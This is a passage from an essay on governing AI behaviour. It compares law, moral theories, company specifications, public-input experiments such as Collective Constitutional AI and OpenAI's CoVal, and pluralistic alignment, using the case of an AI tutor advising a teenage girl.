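A moral theory has the advantage of covering nearly everything, so it could give an answer in the girl's case, where the law could not. A utilitarian tutor would estimate whether telling her parents would make her and her family happier. A Kantian tutor would care more about whether she was deceiving them.

Nay defended law over ethics as a source of norms for AI in several online posts in 2022, and some readers disagreed. One wrote that law expresses human values only partially and has no special status compared with other nonfiction, or even with novels and poems. In this reader's view, an advanced AI system could read all of these and work out for itself what people value.

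Nay answered that ethics is the serious alternative to law, because nobody proposes to govern AI with poetry. He argued that ethics has no widely accepted way to test a theory or settle a dispute, whereas courts do this for law. The critic replied that courts test legal claims only within a system that unjust power can distort, for example by denying some people the vote. The critic added that developers would have to use law as it exists, and doubted that a rule becomes legitimate just because a government imposes it. Nay acknowledged that his arguments depend on democratic governments being able to make law legitimate.

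The critic is right that a good novel about leaving a religious community would teach the tutor more about the girl's situation than all the statutes would. But if her parents demand to know what she told the tutor and the school refuses to tell them, the parents and the school need a court to settle the dispute.

Nay's claim that ethics has no way to settle disputes is slightly too strong. The Catholic Church has officials who rule on moral questions, but non-Catholics don't accept their rulings. So law's advantage over a moral theory is that people with different moral views accept the same courts and legislatures. This is only perceived legitimacy, and Nay needs a further argument, such as the argument from an equal say, to turn it into a moral claim.

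A reader commenting on *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Legal Informatics* (Nay, 2022) suggested that law mostly deals with conflicts of interest, and so may miss moral values too obvious for anyone to fight over. He also pointed out that an AI system aligned with Sharia law might not suit people who live under secular Western law. Nay agreed that law needs other approaches to complement it, and thought a blend of law and ethics could be the most fruitful.

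In another reply, Nay accepted that a person's own AI system could follow whatever ethical framework that person chose, but he objected to choosing one framework for everybody. He wrote that doing so fairly would require something like an elected council on AI ethics whose decisions everyone affected would respect. Such a council would be hard to tell apart from a legislature.

### What a company can offer

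A developer can also guide the tutor with a specification, which can be more flexible than a moral theory because its rules don't all have to follow from one principle. The developer can instruct the tutor to listen, avoid taking sides on religion and suggest that the girl talk to an adult she trusts. She would probably get better advice this way than from a strict utilitarian or Kantian.

The weakness is that people can help shape a document without having the power to change it. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". If the girl's parents dislike the tutor's answer, they can complain to the company or ask the school to buy another product, but neither the company nor the school has to agree.

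A company can sometimes treat a minority better than a legislature does. The immigrant stallholders could not vote on the city tax they paid, and a company with decent managers might have been kinder to them. But they would have had no say in the company either, and its next managers might be less decent.

### Asking a thousand Americans

Developers could reduce this problem by asking the public what their systems should do. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an early experiment of this kind. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements, and could add their own, on an online platform called Polis.

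The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants could add statements only after voting on 30, or on all of them if fewer were available. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.

One statement they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", which they considered unsuitable because the model had no way to report anything. An agent that can send email could report such activity, and many people would now want a say in whether it should.

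To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree with it, and multiplied the two shares together:

*group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B*

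If 90% of a group containing two-thirds of the participants supports a statement, but only 45% of the other group does, the statement has 75% support overall, and a parliament that voted the same way would pass it easily. But its group-aware consensus is only 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, which is too low to enter the final constitution, where the lowest score was 0.723. No statement could get in with less than about 72% support in either group, even if everyone in the other group agreed with it.

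This protects the smaller group much better than majority voting does, but it doesn't protect a minority too small to form a group of its own. Suppose 5% of participants belong to a strict religious community, and the software puts them all in the smaller group, where they make up 15% of the members. If they all reject a statement that everyone else in their group and 90% of the larger group accept, the statement scores 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, and is included.

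The 0.723 threshold also had no justification beyond matching the size of Anthropic's existing constitution. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers accepted public statements, starting with the highest scores, until they had the same number. This made technical sense because they wanted to compare two models trained in the same way on documents of similar length. But if Anthropic had written a shorter constitution, the public's version would have contained fewer principles.

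About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested.

The experiment did not settle what a model should do when its principles conflict. Under the public constitution, the model was supposed to choose the response that was both friendliest and most honest, but the girl's question may not have an answer that is both. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. Kolt and colleagues think law handles these conflicts better because courts have developed methods for weighing competing values. When a court assesses proportionality, for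 example, it asks whether a restriction serves a legitimate purpose, whether a milder one would work, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. Judges can apply this test badly, but they have to explain how they applied it.

### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI described a more international attempt in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to its Model Spec.

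The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI proposed changes based on the disagreements, then decided internally which to adopt, postpone or reject. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated steps might not provide enough legitimacy. Its position was much like that of a parliament that surveys 1,000 people and keeps every decision for itself, except that voters can remove a parliament.

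In January 2026 OpenAI released more of what those people had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, published in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict with each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

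A prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal shows what the core version can lose. The full version has one criterion for including the Islamic context that explains why people there practise and accept polygyny, and another for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version has neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. Most people would probably be happy with such an answer, but the person who wanted the Islamic context would find it incomplete.

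Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether these criteria predict what people like, by having 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, they matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time and an individual participant's ranking a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system that used the criteria to choose answers for one particular person would therefore often choose wrongly.

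In all of this work so far, the company has organised the consultation and decided what to do with the results. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could write principles for a tutor. A company couldn't choose the questions for an independent assembly, but the assembly couldn't make the company follow its answers either. A legislature could give it that power, and public input would then get its authority from law.

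### Letting systems differ

The girl's school might not need a national answer at all. Research on pluralistic alignment looks for ways to make AI systems serve people with different values, instead of averaging those values into one. Researchers in this field distinguish three kinds of pluralism, and each would change what the tutor does:

- A system with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The tutor would explain why some people would tell their parents now, why others would wait, and why a few would never tell them.
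- A steerable system answers from whatever perspective someone selects. A Catholic school could have a Catholic tutor, and a secular school a secular one.
- A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 70% of them would advise her to tell her parents, the tutor would give this advice to about 70% of the teenagers who asked.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but seems a poor way to advise anyone, because the answer the girl gets would depend on chance. Overton pluralism suits her better, though someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the tutor leaves out the view that she should pray about it first, some parents will think it has taken a side.

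Steerable systems go furthest towards letting people live by their own values, and companies are already moving towards them. OpenAI presents personalisation as a response to the fact that no single set of behaviours suits everyone, and has suggested that future models might have several defaults, each reflecting different values. Users who lost a national vote on how an AI system should talk about religion could then choose a different setting.

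This works only for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, so it wouldn't protect the town from the paving firm's agent. In a similar case in *CoVal*, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A system that adapted completely to the manager's values would help him, but the women he turned away would not have agreed to those settings.

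Steering also requires deciding whose settings count. The girl uses the tutor, but the school bought it, and her parents may have chosen the school for its religion. If the school sets the tutor to encourage faith, it respects the community's values but overrides hers. Better steering techniques can't resolve this, because the tutor could follow the girl, her parents or the school equally well. Societies usually settle such questions through laws on guardianship, schooling, privacy and the age at which children can make their own decisions.

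### People who always lose

People who accept losing a vote because everyone had an equal say can reasonably expect to win sometimes. A persistent minority is a group that loses nearly every time on the matters it cares about most, usually because it is small and few others share its interests. Christiano thinks democracy has less authority over such a group, because its members' votes affect their lives so little that their equality is mostly formal.

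Legal systems often deal with disagreement by leaving room for people to live differently. Around 1970, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Amish parents, who believed that high school would draw their children away from their religion, kept them at home after the eighth grade, and a court fined them five dollars each. The Supreme Court ruled for the parents in 1972. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without asking all of the children, one of whom might have wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut.

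Building law into every AI system could reduce this room in two ways. First, a legislature might pass a uniform rule, such as a requirement that AI tutors in schools tell parents about any serious personal problem a pupil mentions. Before the rule, a strict religious school might always have told parents, while another school left the decision to the teacher. Afterwards, every AI tutor in the country would tell them, and a community that objected could not quietly ignore the rule.

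The second way doesn't need a new statute. A developer who treats law as a guide to society's values might notice that parents have legal authority over their children's education, infer that society sides with parents in general, and train the tutor to do the same. But the legislature may have said nothing about the girl's question because people disagreed and it wanted families and schools to decide. If so, the developer would have set a national policy where the legislature chose not to.

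O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a legal floor with room for varied values above it, which answers the second worry fairly well. The Amish school and the secular school could have tutors that disagreed about religion, as long as both tutors obeyed the laws against child abuse. When the law doesn't address a choice, this approach leaves the choice open and doesn't treat the law's silence as a reason to prefer any option.

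A floor can also protect a minority from its neighbours, which variation alone can't do. In many countries, the manager who doesn't want to hire women would be breaking employment law whatever values he had chosen for his AI system. Under *CoVal*'s core criteria for his question, the model should warn him about the penalties for discrimination and shouldn't encourage him to advertise jobs only to men. The core criteria omit one from the full version, that the model should object clearly on moral grounds, perhaps because under another criterion it shouldn't scold him. A law against discrimination would protect the women whether or not the participants agreed about the model's tone.

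But a legal floor doesn't guarantee variety above it. Companies may keep their own defaults because one product is cheaper to make and test than fifty. If three companies supply nearly all the tutors, a small community may find none that offers what it wants, even though the law would allow it. A legislature can also add requirements until little room for variety is left, and it may want to do so often once it discovers how easily it can control every tutor in the country.

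Legislators could deal with both problems. They could require large developers to let schools and users change some defaults, much as telephone companies in many countries have to let customers keep their numbers when they switch providers. They could also give communities exemptions or leave some decisions to local councils, and an agent that follows the law would then have to respect those differences. But a persistent minority has to persuade the majority to pass such measures, so it still depends on constitutional rights and on courts willing to enforce them.

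### Where law has the better claim

Law has an advantage over other sources of norms on questions that a whole society has to settle together, because it gives more people a say. But it offers little guidance to a girl deciding whether to talk to her parents. A legislature could extend the law to cover her question, but this would make life harder for families who disagree with the majority, and those families have the most reason to want the question left out of the law.

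Law has a much better claim as a constraint. When an AI system's conduct affects people who disagree and can't opt out, somebody has to make a decision that binds them all. No moral theory is generally accepted, a company has no mandate to decide for everyone, and a survey of 1,000 people can't bind the rest. Letting everyone choose their own settings doesn't help people who are affected by somebody else's choice. A reasonably fair legislature is the best of these options, even if its law is a compromise that nobody much likes.

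Law also decides who may choose when it leaves a choice open, a role its defenders mention less often. The other sources of norms work better once that is clear. The users or communities that the law entitles to choose can set their own systems' values within legal limits. Public input can supply defaults for people who haven't chosen, preferably under a rule that requires support from every large group. The developer still has to decide what remains, and can draw on moral theories for arguments.

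Under this arrangement, the law would determine whether the school could tell the girl's parents, and the school could choose how its tutor talked about religion. If the school made no choice, the tutor might follow a default that most people could accept, such as helping her think through what might happen and suggesting that she talk to an adult she trusts. She would still have less say than anyone else involved, since she is too young to vote and did not choose the school.
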